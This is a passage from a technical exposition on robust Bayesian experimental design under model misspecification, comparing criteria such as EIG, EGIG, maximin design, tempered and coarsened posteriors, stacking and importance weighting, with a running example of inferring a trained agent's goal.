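The strategy of choosing experiments on which theories disagree is close to disagreement sampling. Its failure resembles that of the line fitted at its two ends, which matched every tested input but was wrong in between. More surprisingly, trying to falsify a theory did no better. This may be because a scientist has to use some theory to judge where another is likely to fail. But the scientists and their world were simulated, and the ranking of strategies may depend on how the simulation represents theories and experiments.

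Choosing experiments at random also requires defining the set to choose from. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments* (2022), a commentary on the preprint, describes a hypothetical researcher who studies how well people read charts. Without any theory, this researcher would pick the types of chart at random, along with a judgment for people to make and some compatible data. Someone still has to decide what counts as a type of chart or a judgment. Similarly, an experimenter who draws CoinRun levels at random from a generator that always includes the bright texture will never run test B.

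A compromise is to choose tests adaptively using a flexible statistical model instead of the theories, often a Gaussian process, which assumes little more than that similar tests give similar results. The experimenter runs the test for which the model's estimate of the average result is most uncertain. After tests at x = 0 and x = 1, the next would be at x = 0.5, where the line that fits both ends is furthest from the truth. This avoids the gap that EIG leaves, but the experimenter must still specify which features make two tests similar. The fitted model also predicts behaviour but does not identify a goal, so the experimenter has to compare its predictions with those of the candidates.

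### People and trained systems

ADO is attractive for experiments with people mainly because it saves trials. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, which applies ADO to how people discount delayed rewards, explains that each trial should be as informative as possible, with none wasted. Here, a trial counts as wasted if it reveals little about the assumed model's parameters, even if it would show that the model is wrong.

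Trials are usually much easier to run on a trained system. An experimenter can reset it and run it thousands of times without tiring it. Using the same system throughout also removes the differences between participants that made the forgetting experiments hard to interpret. An error that misleads the experimenter for 80 or 130 trials matters much less over thousands of trials, provided that the true goal is on the list and the prior allows for the true competence. There are also enough trials to measure competence separately and to run tests with an EIG of zero.

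If the true goal is not among the candidates, more runs of test A would only make the experimenter surer of "right end", without showing what the agent does when the texture is gone. The experimenter may then be limited mainly by the variety of situations someone has thought to build, since building a new kind of situation takes more work than rerunning an old one.

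## Design criteria that allow for a wrong model

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for the expected information gain (EIG) that allow for a wrong model. All of them need extra input from the experimenter: an alternative model, a limit on how wrong the model can be, or the mix of situations in which the conclusions have to hold. This input determines which errors the criterion guards against and whether it would ever select test B, the test without the bright texture, on which "coin" and "right end" make the same prediction.

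### Expecting a curve while fitting a line

Box and Draper began this line of work in 1959 with *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*. They considered an experimenter who fits a simple polynomial, such as a straight line, but suspects the true relationship is a polynomial of higher degree. The average prediction error then has one part due to noise and another due to fitting the wrong polynomial, and they looked for the inputs that minimise the total.

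Take the line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1, and suppose that half the tests are at 0.5 − s and half at 0.5 + s. The fitted line approaches y = x − 1/4 + s². After n tests with noise of standard deviation σ, its mean squared error is

1/180 + (s² − 1/12)² + (σ²/n)(1 + 1/(12s²))

The first term is the error of the best line, the second comes from missing that line, and the third is noise. The noise term is smallest at s = 0.5, which puts the tests at the two ends. The second term is zero at s = 0.289, so tests at x = 0.21 and x = 0.79 lead to the best line. The same two inputs work for any quadratic, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how curved the true function is.

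Box and Draper found that even when noise and wrong shape contribute equally to the error, the best design is very close to the one that ignores noise. In this example, the best design for equal contributions would place the tests at 0.19 and 0.81.

However, these inputs protect against little besides a quadratic. If the truth were a line with a bump between 0.4 and 0.6, neither input would fall on the bump. They also don't reveal the quadratic, and neither do tests at the two ends. Box and Draper separately required a design to have a good chance of detecting that the model's shape is wrong.

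### Simulating with one model and analysing with another

Overstall and McGree extend the idea to Bayesian design. The experimenter supplies a designer model for simulating results and a fitted model for analysing the real ones. To score a test, the experimenter simulates results from the designer model, computes the posterior for each result under the fitted model, and averages a measure of loss.

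If the designer model and the fitted model have the same unknown parameters, using the designer model for the analysis as well provably gives an average loss at least as low. The method therefore makes most sense when the designer model is easy to simulate but hard to fit, or when the fitted model is easier to interpret.

The choice of loss matters more when the model may be wrong than in ordinary design. Two possible losses are the entropy of the posterior and self-information, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the correct answer. Their averages are equal if the fitted model generates the data, but usually differ otherwise. Entropy rewards certainty even when the experimenter is wrong, whereas self-information heavily penalises a confident mistake.

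Suppose the designer model is an agent that heads for the texture. Either result of test A leaves one of the two candidates with a posterior of 0.9, so the entropy falls by 0.531 bits. An experimenter who chose tests by how much they reduce entropy would therefore keep running A, even with the right designer model.

In one example, Overstall and McGree estimate the parameters of nonlinear models that don't quite match the process they describe. The resulting designs are a compromise between the usual designs and ones that spread the tests over the whole range.

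### A score that can be negative

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose a score that works like self-information. Their Expected Generalized Information Gain (EGIG) is the average rise in the log-probability of the correct answer when the data come from an alternative truth but the experimenter updates with the original model. For a list of candidates, it is

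EGIG = Σ p*(c, y) log₂ [m_c(y) / m̄(y)]

where p*(c, y) is the probability, under the alternative, that candidate c is correct and the test gives result y. As before, m_c is that candidate's prediction and m̄ is the pooled prediction. If the alternative is the same as the original model, EGIG equals EIG. Otherwise it can be negative, which means that the experimenter should expect the test to move probability away from the correct answer.

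When every candidate is wrong, "correct" has to mean the candidate that fits best over the target distribution. This candidate is "coin" for the earlier mix of 80% test C, 10% test A and 10% test B, and "right end" if the three tests have equal shares. The table gives the scores at equal priors, with the texture agent as the alternative.

| Test | EIG | EGIG if mostly C | EGIG if equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
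| A | 0.531 | −1.371 | −0.103 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.191 | 0.027 | −0.421 |

With the first target distribution, the experimenter switches from A to C, which is an improvement because A leads to "right end" and C to "coin". With equal shares, B has the highest score, but only because A and C have negative scores. A favours "right end" in the long run, but a single "left" lowers the log-probability of "right end" so much that one run does harm on average. The candidates agree on B, so its result doesn't change the posterior, and EGIG is zero for any such test, whatever the alternative.

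Computing these scores also required knowing the agent's actual behaviour, which served as the alternative. Someone who can describe that behaviour can add "texture" to the candidates and keep using EIG. With three equally probable candidates, test A has the highest EIG, at 0.381 bits, just ahead of B at 0.365. After a single "right" on A, the EIG of B is 0.390 bits, more than twice that of any other test. An alternative is therefore most useful when it can't serve as a candidate, for example because it describes a general kind of error instead of a goal.

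Catanach and Das suggest calculating how quickly EGIG changes when the truth moves slightly away from the model, which doesn't require a specific alternative. In one example, they choose an extra sensor reading for a simplified F-16 aircraft model whose equations of motion may be slightly wrong. The possible readings differed little in EIG, but their sensitivity to such errors varied by a factor of about four, so giving up a little EIG could make the design considerably more robust.

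An experimenter can do the same calculation for goals by imagining small errors in each predicted probability. Test C is then about half as sensitive as test A, but it has only about a third of A's EIG. Test B has no sensitivity, so it is the most robust by this measure, but it is also the least informative. Catanach and Das propose a separate score, the Expected Discriminatory Information, for discovering that a model is wrong, which EGIG isn't meant to do.

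### How more information can do harm

A negative score conflicts with a basic principle of Bayesian design, that more information never hurts on average. Test A is more informative than test B in Blackwell's sense if someone who doesn't know the truth could reproduce B's results by adding noise to A's. Blackwell proved that, when there are finitely many possible truths, the more informative test is at least as good for every decision. A score satisfies Blackwell monotonicity if it never rates a less informative test above a more informative one.

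The principle assumes that people use the information correctly. In the running example with mostly C as the target, an experimenter who reads the result of test A loses 1.371 bits on average. One who sees only the noisy report described earlier, which is as informative as test C if one of the candidates is true, loses 0.443 bits, and one who ignores the result loses nothing.

Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, show that this is a general problem. When the model or the inference method is wrong, the tests ranked as most informative can amplify the bias and produce confident but incorrect conclusions. Blackwell monotonicity then fails as an axiom for judging tests, and EGIG does not obey it. Callahan and Catanach replace the usual axioms with a more general framework and prove that EGIG satisfies the new axioms as a score that penalises inference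 errors. They also derive a measure that penalises errors in the model itself.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies experiments whose results someone else will use according to a fixed rule. Suppose there are finitely many possible truths, and the rule depends on the data only through the posterior b that a correct analysis would give. Let r(b) be the expected loss from following the rule at b. The paper shows that more information never raises the expected loss if and only if r is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. A more informative test spreads the correct posterior over more extreme values without changing its average, and when r is concave, that spread can't raise the expected loss.

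For example, suppose that one of two goals is true and a user counts every result three times, perhaps because they replayed the same recorded run and treated the replays as independent. A test moves the correct posterior for the first goal from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, each with probability one half. The user's posterior moves to 0.93 or 0.07, and their loss, measured as average self-information, rises from 1 bit to 1.21 bits, so they would have done better without the test. A test that revealed the goal with certainty would reduce the loss to zero. The loss therefore rises on either side of 0.5 before it falls, which means it is not concave.

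Iqbal and Rainforth also divide the expected loss into the loss from the best use of the data and the extra loss from the rule's mistakes. A more informative test can increase the second by more than it reduces the first. They treat the failure that Callahan and Catanach describe as a special case of this. The concavity condition is narrower, though, and its assumptions often fail when an experimenter's list lacks the true goal. The experimenter's conclusion may then depend on details of the results that wouldn't affect a correct posterior.

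A test also probably cannot be safe under every possible error. *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* (Kornemann, 2026) considers people who also learn from background sources they misunderstand. For any new source, some misunderstanding of the background sources would make it harmful to such a person. To rule out harm, whoever provides the information has to know how the person perceives the background sources, not just how those sources really work.

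### Limiting how wrong the model can be

The experimenter can also consider every alternative within some distance of the model, rather than supplying a particular one, and score each test by its worst case. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, do this for the prior, because a different prior can change which test has the highest EIG. Their score is a simplified version of EIG, minimised over an ambiguity set of all priors within a chosen KL divergence of the original.

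This protects an experimenter who gave the candidates the wrong probabilities, but not one who left out the true goal. In the running example, A has the highest EIG under every prior, so it also has the highest worst-case EIG.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow the candidates' predictions to be wrong as well. They imagine a game against an opponent who knows how the experimenter chooses tests. The opponent replaces the model with another joint distribution of goals and results, chosen to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. Without a limit, the opponent could make every test useless by making the results independent of the goal. The experimenter therefore sets a misspecification budget, which is the largest KL divergence allowed between the replacement and the original.

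The budget corresponds to a number α between 0 and 1, and a larger budget means a smaller α. The solution of the game gives each test a score called Sibson's mutual information:

I_α = [α / (α − 1)] log₂ Σ_y [Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ(y)^α]^(1/α)

The score approaches EIG as α approaches 1 and falls to zero for every test as α approaches 0. For α just below 1, it is roughly EIG minus a penalty for tests whose information gain varies a lot between outcomes. The solution also changes the updating rule, so the experimenter raises the probability of the result under each candidate to the power α before applying Bayes' rule. Abdulsamad and colleagues call the resulting distribution a tilted posterior. With α = 0.5, a "right" on test A multiplies the odds for "right end" by 3 instead of 9.

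At equal priors and α = 0.5, A scores 0.322 bits, C scores 0.102 and B scores 0. Changing α would not change the order of A and C, because C is in effect a noisier version of A, and adding noise can't increase Sibson's mutual information. B scores 0 at every α.

A larger budget doesn't help, because any budget large enough to cover the agent's real behaviour on B makes all three tests look worthless. That behaviour is 1.97 bits away from the shared prediction, so the budget must be at least 1.97 bits. An opponent needs only 0.74 bits to make the result of A independent of the goal, and 0.21 bits to do the same for C.

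Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems, with 10,000 experiments each. In one, the experimenter fits a line to data with more extreme noise than the model assumes. With the best tests under each criterion, the typical error in the estimates was 0.257 for standard design and updating (α = 1) and 0.247 for α = 0.056. With random tests, the tilted posterior alone reduced the error much more, from 0.682 to 0.462.

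In the other problem, an experimenter divides 100 subjects between two variants of a product to estimate their success rates, and the counts vary more than the model assumes. With α = 0.147, the robust method reduced the typical error from 0.106 to 0.071. The standard method assigned 41 subjects to the first variant, and the robust method assigned none. The robust design was therefore less varied, which an experimenter might not have expected. In both problems, the model had the right average outcome and was wrong only about the variation around it. A missing goal is a different kind of error, and these simulations don't show how the method would handle it.

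The score has to be estimated by simulation in most problems, so Abdulsamad and colleagues recommend choosing tests at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the estimated score. B therefore always has some chance of selection, but with the setting used in their experiments and α = 0.5, that chance would be about e^223,000 times smaller than A's. They acknowledge that preparing for the worst case can be too conservative, and that nobody yet has a good way to adjust α as results come in.

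### Keeping the tests close to the target distribution

Tang and colleagues need neither an alternative model nor a limit on the error. The experimenter supplies the target distribution instead. Their first rule, R-I (for representative and informative), scores a test d by

R-I(d) = EIG(d) × [1 − λM(history + d) / M(history)]

where M is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far the tests run so far are from the target distribution. A test that brings the mix closer to the target has a smaller ratio and so a higher score. The parameter λ sets how much this matters, and λ = 0 gives ordinary EIG.

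The second rule, R-IDeA, adds de-amplification, which means making the estimation error offset some of the misspecification error. It multiplies R-I by a factor between 0 and 1 that is larger where the fitted model's prediction is far from that of the best model in the set. Since nobody knows the best model, Tang and colleagues train a stand-in that must match the results so far but differ from the fitted model.

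They compared the two rules with EIG and random choice in three simulations. The first fits a line to a quadratic. The second locates several sound sources by measuring the total intensity at chosen places. The third chooses when to take blood samples in the 24 hours after a dose, to learn how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug. R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error in all three misspecified cases. In the quadratic example, using the true best model instead of the stand-in made little difference.

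In the sound and drug simulations, R-IDeA also chose the least representative tests of the four methods. In the sound simulation, the error under EIG and R-I rose slightly as their tests came closer to the target distribution. Representativeness alone therefore doesn't explain which method does best.

Tang and colleagues attribute the success of R-IDeA to de-amplification, which may be right, but the rule doesn't measure it directly. They define a test as de-amplifying if the fitted model differs from the best model in the same direction as the best model differs from the truth. The rule uses only the size of the difference between the fitted model and the best model. They state a theorem that a large enough difference guarantees de-amplification, but it is hard to see how this could hold in general. If the best model is 0.1 too high, a fitted model below it differs in the opposite direction,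 however far below it is. They also note that the three properties affect one another, and that choosing the parameters well is an open problem.

Both rules multiply EIG by the factor in brackets, so B always scores zero. An experimenter using these rules can still end up running B, because that factor can be negative for the other tests. Suppose λ = 1, the target distribution is again 80% C, 10% A and 10% B, and the three tests count as equally different from one another. If the experimenter starts with A, R-I then selects C six times. Another A or C would then take the mix further from the target, so both have negative scores and the eighth test is B. With λ = 0.9, A or C always has a positive score, so the experimenter never runs B.

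A target distribution has a practical advantage over an alternative model because the experimenter doesn't have to know that the texture matters. The experimenter only has to use situations like those the agent will face, some of which may lack the texture. If they all have it, the rule doesn't protect against this error.

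## Updating more slowly: tempered and generalized posteriors

Seven "right" results in ten runs of test A put the odds of "right end" over "coin" at 6,561 to 1, although neither is the agent's goal. One response is to keep the candidates and tests but change the updating rule so that each result moves the probabilities less.

The simplest version uses the likelihood, meaning the probability that a candidate gave to the observed results, and raises it to a power w between 0 and 1:

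tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. The tilted posterior of maximin design has the same form.

With w = 0.2, a "right" on test A multiplies the odds for "right end" by 9^0.2 = 1.55 instead of 9. The ten runs then give odds of 5.8 to 1, or a posterior of 0.85 instead of 0.9998. But a fixed power only slows the updating. Fifty typical runs at power 0.2 give the same odds as ten runs under Bayes' rule, and a hundred give 43 million to 1. The average drift of the log-odds is a fifth as large but has the same sign, so on any fixed mix of tests the posterior still concentrates on the same candidate.

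Tempering resembles assuming more noise, but it doesn't change each candidate's prediction. "Right end" still predicts 0.9 on test A, so comparing that with the observed 70% reveals the misfit.

### What a fixed power can and cannot prevent

Each goal predicts success more confidently in a different one of two tests, D and E. The experimenter runs E while goal 1 is ahead and D while goal 2 is ahead. A fixed power changes the size of the lead but not which goal has it, so for the same results, an experimenter who updates slowly runs exactly the same tests as one who updates quickly.

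If the agent succeeds 95% of the time on both tests, the leading goal tends to pull further ahead even with tempering. Two runs that stop at a posterior of 0.99 still give opposite verdicts half the time, though they take longer to stop. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, leads tend to shrink, and tempering helps a lot. At power 0.2, either goal has a posterior of at least 0.99 less than 0.1% of the time, compared with roughly a quarter of the time under Bayes' rule, because chance alone rarely produces a long enough run of results favoring one goal.

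Tempering with a fixed power therefore protects mainly against certainty that comes from luck, and only delays certainty that comes from a steady drift towards a wrong goal.

### Learning the power from the data

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes a case where Bayes' rule fails even to pick out the best-fitting candidate. The models are curves of increasing complexity, all of which assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. In the simplest example, the true average of y is zero at every x, so the simplest model has the right curve. But about half of the data points lie exactly at (0, 0), with no noise, and the rest are noisy.

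The posterior favours complicated curves that swing far from zero. If there is no limit on complexity, it moves to worse and more complicated models as the data accumulate. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a pool of complicated curves can give predictions with little spread at x = 0, where the curves agree, and more spread elsewhere, where they differ. The pooled prediction imitates the uneven noise, which no single model can do. Bayes' rule gives these curves high weight because their pooled predictions are good, even though almost every curve predicts badly by itself.

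Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the power by scoring the models individually instead of scoring their pooled prediction. For each power in a list, it goes through the results in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier results, and records the models' log-loss on the next result, averaged over that posterior. (A model's log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the result.) It then selects the power with the lowest total. In their simulations, SafeBayes chose low powers when this failure occurred, and the predictions improved considerably.

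SafeBayes would not help with test A, because it solves the problem of missing the best-fitting candidate, and here the best-fitting candidate is itself wrong. "Right end" is the better of the two candidates, so the average member's score improves as the posterior moves towards it. Averaged over the possible results, that score is best at the largest power in the list. A short, fixed list of goals also can't fail the way the curves do, because enough data will always identify its best-fitting member if there is one.

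### Capping the total evidence

Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, make the power fall as results accumulate. Bayes' rule conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. They condition instead on the model having produced data close to the observed data, since a model that is only approximately right can't be expected to do more. If closeness means a small KL divergence, and the allowed distance has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with power

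w = α / (α + n)

where n is the number of results. However large n becomes, the results together never count for more than α results would under Bayes' rule. This is the coarsened posterior.

For typical results on test A, the odds for "right end" are:

| Updating rule | 10 runs | 100 runs | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 6,561 | about 10³⁸ | no limit |
| Power 0.2 | 5.8 | 43 million | no limit |
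| Power 10/(10 + n) | 81 | about 2,950 | 6,561 |

The last row levels off because the expected log-odds after n runs are 1.268n × 10/(10 + n) bits, which approaches 12.7. That limit still corresponds to a posterior of 0.9998. To keep the posterior of "right end" below 0.9 in the long run, the experimenter would need an α of 2.5 or less.

The coarsened posterior works best when the candidates are almost equally wrong. With 26 runs of A and 74 of C, Bayes' rule usually gives one candidate or the other a posterior above 0.99. The coarsened posterior with α = 10 almost never does this, and in about two-thirds of experiments it lies between 0.23 and 0.77. As n grows, the power falls faster than the chance fluctuations in the log-odds grow, so the posterior returns to one half.

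An experimenter who knows roughly how wrong the candidates are can set 1/α to that amount, measured with natural logarithms. On test A, "right end" is 0.154 from the truth, so α would be 6.5 and the posterior would level off at 0.997. On test B, it is 1.36 from the truth, so α would be 0.73 and the posterior would stay below about 0.66 however many times A was run. Setting α to 0.73 gives a sensible amount of doubt, but the experimenter would have to run B to find that value.

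### Other losses in place of the likelihood

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, go further and allow any measure of how badly a candidate did. Their update is

Gibbs posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

where the loss is a total over the results and w, often called the learning rate, can be any positive number. Using the log-loss gives the tempered posterior, and setting w = 1 as well gives Bayes' rule. As data accumulate, the Gibbs posterior generally favours the candidate with the smallest average loss, which need not be the one with the smallest KL divergence.

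The choice of loss can change which candidate a test favours. If "coin" predicts the detour in test C with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8, Bayes' rule favours "right end" on that test, as before. Squared error limits the penalty for a surprise to 1, and it favours "coin", whose average squared distance from the true probability is 0.084, compared with 0.16 for "right end".

With squared error, the winning candidate still depends on the mix of tests. With the original predictions, "right end" wins if test A makes up more than 32% of the runs, and "coin" wins otherwise. Under Bayes' rule, the threshold was 26%.

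Overstall and colleagues explain that Gibbs updating is coherent, meaning that updating on two batches of results in turn gives the same posterior as updating on both at once. This holds for a fixed w. The coarsened posterior lacks this property because each new result lowers the weight of all the earlier ones, so the experimenter has to recompute the posterior from the whole record.

### Choosing tests with a Gibbs posterior

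A Gibbs posterior may not include a model that predicts results, so it doesn't by itself provide a way to score a test in advance. Overstall and colleagues therefore use a designer distribution to predict results, which has the same role as the designer model of Overstall and McGree. In their main examples, this distribution gives every distinct test its own average result, with no pattern across tests. It can't be used to learn a pattern, but it is flexible enough to be close to the truth.

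In one example, an experimenter has 16 runs to fit a quadratic surface in three variables, which has ten coefficients. The standard design uses 16 different settings. The Gibbs design under squared-error loss uses only ten, and the other six runs are repeats, which give an estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on the surface. The method needs this estimate to set w. If the quadratic is right, the Gibbs design is 85% as efficient as the standard one. But ten coefficients can exactly match the average results at ten settings, so with this design the experimenter could not discover that the surface isn't quadratic.

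Overstall and colleagues also tried a different loss, based on first fitting a flexible curve to the results and then choosing the quadratic closest to that curve over the whole region. The best designs under this loss were very different, spreading the tests over the region much like designs made for that purpose. In two further examples, with counts and survival times, the Gibbs designs again included more tests in the interior than the Bayesian designs.

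Caution reduces efficiency when the standard model is correct. In the survival example, the Gibbs design was then 27% as efficient as the Bayesian design with 10 runs and 68% as efficient with 50. Overstall and colleagues conclude that making strong assumptions that are false loses more than avoiding ones that are true. This is doubtful for the count data, where they report a larger difference between the designs when the strong assumptions hold than when they don't.

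*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses no designer distribution. It scores each test by its Gibbs expected information gain, which is the average KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior. This average weights each possible result in proportion to the mean of exp(−w × loss) over the candidates. Results that the loss marks as suspect therefore have less influence on both the choice of tests and the updating. With equal priors and power 0.2, the scores in the running example are 0.034 bits for A, 0.009 for C and 0 for B, so the experimenter still begins with A.

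They tested the method on simulated problems in which some results were corrupted or the noise differed from what the model assumed. One problem is to locate two signal sources from 30 measurements, and another is to learn how a drug passes through the body from five blood samples. To create outliers, they subtracted a large random amount from each result with probability 30% in the first problem and 50% in the second. They compared a simple power with weighted score matching, a loss that gives little weight to results far from the current prediction. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy between predicted and true results (lower is better).

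| Problem | Standard method | Power only | Weighted score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources, no outliers | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Sources, outliers | 0.124 | 0.087 | 0.039 |
| Drug, no outliers | 0.111 | 0.264 | 0.348 |
| Drug, outliers | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.367 |

Most of the improvement from score matching came from the updating, not the choice of tests. When Barlas and colleagues kept the ordinary EIG for choosing tests and changed only the updating, the error with outliers fell to 0.051 for the sources and 0.399 for the drug. These reductions were about four-fifths of the full improvement in each problem. In a third problem, about a person's preferences between baskets of goods, random tests with tempered updating had an error of 0.155, nearly as low as the full method's 0.150, compared with 0.205 for the standard method.

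Which method does better also depends on the measure. In the drug problem with outliers, the standard method had a lower root mean square error (1.92) than score matching (3.03). Barlas and colleagues give more weight to the measure in the table because it compares whole distributions.

They say that they studied outliers and wrong noise assumptions, not models with the wrong functional form. A missing goal is much closer to a wrong functional form. In their regression problem, most methods put their tests at the ends of the range, where they would not reveal a curve. Discounting surprising results could even do harm here, because an agent that turns away when the texture is missing produces results that look like outliers to an experimenter who believes the goal is "right end".

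### Setting the power, and what the answer means

Barlas and colleagues say the learning rate should ideally depend on how wrong the model and the prior are, which nobody knows beforehand. They chose 0.2 for the drug problem because half of the results were likely to be outliers, but a real experimenter would seldom know that. Even so, 0.2 was a poor choice for the simple power. Its predictions under misspecification got worse as more results came in, and higher powers did better. In the regression problem, where the prior was far from the truth, slow updating hurt because the experimenter had only ten tests to correct the prior.

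A low power can also make the tests harder to score. Barlas and colleagues estimate their score from simulated results, and at a power of 0.4 the effective sample size was only about a third of the number of simulations, compared with 97% at a power of 0.8.

Overstall and colleagues list several methods that Bissiri and colleagues proposed. One fixes the weight of the prior relative to the data, and another treats that weight as unknown and gives it a prior. A third matches the spread of the posterior to how much the estimate would vary across repeated experiments. The third is attractive because ordinary posteriors are often far more certain than repeated experiments would justify. But almost every set of a hundred runs of test A favours "right end", so a posterior matched to that agreement could still be nearly certain.

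Most of these methods also need data, but an experimenter choosing the first test has none. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore treat the power as a judgment made in advance, like the prior.

This makes a tempered probability hard to interpret. If an experimenter had recorded every run five times by mistake, a power of 0.2 would exactly undo the error, and the posterior would have its usual meaning. The runs of test A are independent, so they need no such correction. The posterior of 0.85 for "right end" therefore combines the evidence that it predicts better than "coin" with a decision about how far to trust the comparison. Someone who chose a power of 0.1 would report 0.71 from the same ten runs, and the runs could not determine which number was right. Neither number is the probability that "right end" is the agent's goal, which is zero.

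### Mixing the candidates instead of choosing one

Stacking gives up the idea that one candidate should win. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the analyst predicts each result from a model fitted to the other results, and then finds the weights for which the weighted average of the models' predictions does best. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. They maximise

Σᵢ log [v₁m₁(yᵢ) + v₂m₂(yᵢ) + …]

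where vₖ is the weight of model k and mₖ(yᵢ) is the probability it gives to result i when fitted without that result.

In one of their examples, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and the candidates are normal distributions with whole-number means from 1 to 8. The ordinary posterior eventually puts all its weight on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking mixes mostly the candidates with means 3 and 4, and this mixture is closer to the true distribution than either candidate alone.

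The two goals have no free parameters, so leaving out a result doesn't change their predictions. If the system goes right in seven of ten runs on test A, stacking gives "right end" a weight of 0.75 and "coin" a weight of 0.25, because the mixture then predicts a 0.7 probability of going right. The weights are the same if it goes right in seventy of a hundred runs. Stacking therefore removes the false certainty without requiring us to choose a power.

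The weights still depend on the tests. With test C alone, "coin" gets a weight of 0.8. With equal numbers of A and C, "right end" gets about 0.6, and the mixture predicts 0.58 on A and 0.50 on C. The true value is 0.7 on both. The mixture's mean squared error is 0.027, compared with 0.10 for "right end" alone, so the mixture is the better choice for an experimenter who only wants to forecast behaviour on those tests.

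The weights do not describe the agent. An agent that pursued the right end three-quarters of the time and the coin otherwise would produce the results on test A, but it would take the detour in test C only 42.5% of the time. The real agent takes it 70% of the time.

Mixing can help on tests A and C because the truth lies between the two predictions. On test B both candidates predict "right" with probability 0.9, so every weighted average of their predictions is also 0.9, including the average under any tempered or coarsened posterior. If the loss depends only on the prediction and the result, the two candidates also have equal losses on every run of B, so these runs don't change the Gibbs posterior. After a thousand runs of B in which the agent went right 200 times, all of these methods would still predict a 90% chance of "right" on the next run.

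## Random tests and importance weights

An experimenter can also keep the candidates and choose tests partly at random. If they know how likely each test was to be selected, they can correct for the tests that came up too often or too rarely.

Let t(d) be the share of test d in the target distribution, and q(d) the probability that the experimenter selects it. Each result then gets the importance weight

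w(d) = t(d) / q(d)

so a test that comes up ten times too rarely counts ten times. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains why this correction can be exact: the algorithm sets the selection probabilities itself, so it knows how biased its sample is.

Suppose a candidate's average loss on test d is L(d). The average weighted loss of one selected test is then

Σ q(d) × [t(d) / q(d)] × L(d) = Σ t(d) L(d)

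which is the candidate's loss over the target distribution. Since q cancels, the weighted average is unbiased for any selection probabilities above zero. They can even depend on earlier results, because the cancellation happens again at every step.

Importance weighting fails for a test that the experimenter never selects. The sum then lacks the term t(d)L(d), and no weight on the other tests can restore it. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) proves that the estimated loss is then too low by exactly the contribution of the skipped cases. In the running example, an experimenter who maximises expected information gain (EIG) runs only test A, so every result gets the same weight and "right end" still ranks first.

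### Nine adaptive tests for every random one

Suppose the target distribution is 5% A, 60% B and 35% C. "Coin" is the best-fitting candidate, because test A counts against it by 0.05 × 1.268 = 0.063 bits, test C counts for it by 0.35 × 0.448 = 0.157 bits, and test B favours neither candidate. The experimenter chooses 90% of the tests by EIG, which always selects A, and draws the other 10% from the target distribution.

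| Test | Target share | Selection probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.055 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.060 | 10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.035 | 10 |

The unweighted results favour "right end" by an average of 1.13 bits per test, but weighting them reverses the preference to "coin" by 0.094 bits, its true advantage under the target distribution.

However, the evidence is much weaker than the number of tests suggests. A hundred tests typically include about 90 runs of A, with a total weight of 5, while the other nine or ten runs share a weight of 95. A common measure of how much such a sample is worth is the effective sample size,

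(Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 10.5 here. Increasing the random share to half would raise it to about 52. An experimenter who wants a posterior should therefore scale the weights to add up to about 10.5 instead of 100. Otherwise a single detour on test C would multiply the odds for "coin" by 18,000. With the scaled weights, a hundred tests typically give "coin" odds of only 2 to 1.

Tang and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error of a misspecified model. The bound is proportional to the largest ratio of a test's target probability to its selection probability. That ratio is 10 in this design. It is infinite under pure EIG, which their theorem doesn't cover because it assumes that every possible test has some chance of being selected.

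The experimenter could also analyse only the random tests, without weights. The table compares the two analyses with an experiment in which every test is random.

| Results used | Chance that "coin" is ahead after 100 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 10% that are random | 60% | 4,100 |
| All, with weights | 65% | 2,600 |
| All, when every test is random | 79% | 410 |

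Weighting works better than discarding the adaptive tests because the 90 runs of A show accurately how the candidates compare on A. The gain is modest and may be zero. For example, when an experimenter fits a line with tests at its two ends, those two exact inputs have a target probability of zero, so the weights discard them anyway. Analysing the random tests on their own is also simpler and doesn't require a record of the selection probabilities. But both analyses need far more tests than a fully random experiment, because nine-tenths of the runs are of a test that makes up a twentieth of the target.

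With only three tests, all repeatable, the experimenter doesn't need random selection. They could run each test a fixed number of times and combine the results in the target proportions. Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey sampling, divides the runs in proportion to each test's target share times the spread of its results. To compare the two candidates, it would assign 22% of the runs to A, 78% to C and none to B. About 140 runs would then give "coin" a 95% chance of being ahead. But the experimenter would need to know the spreads at least roughly. Random selection is more useful when there are too many possible situations to run them all.

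### What the weights cost when a candidate is true

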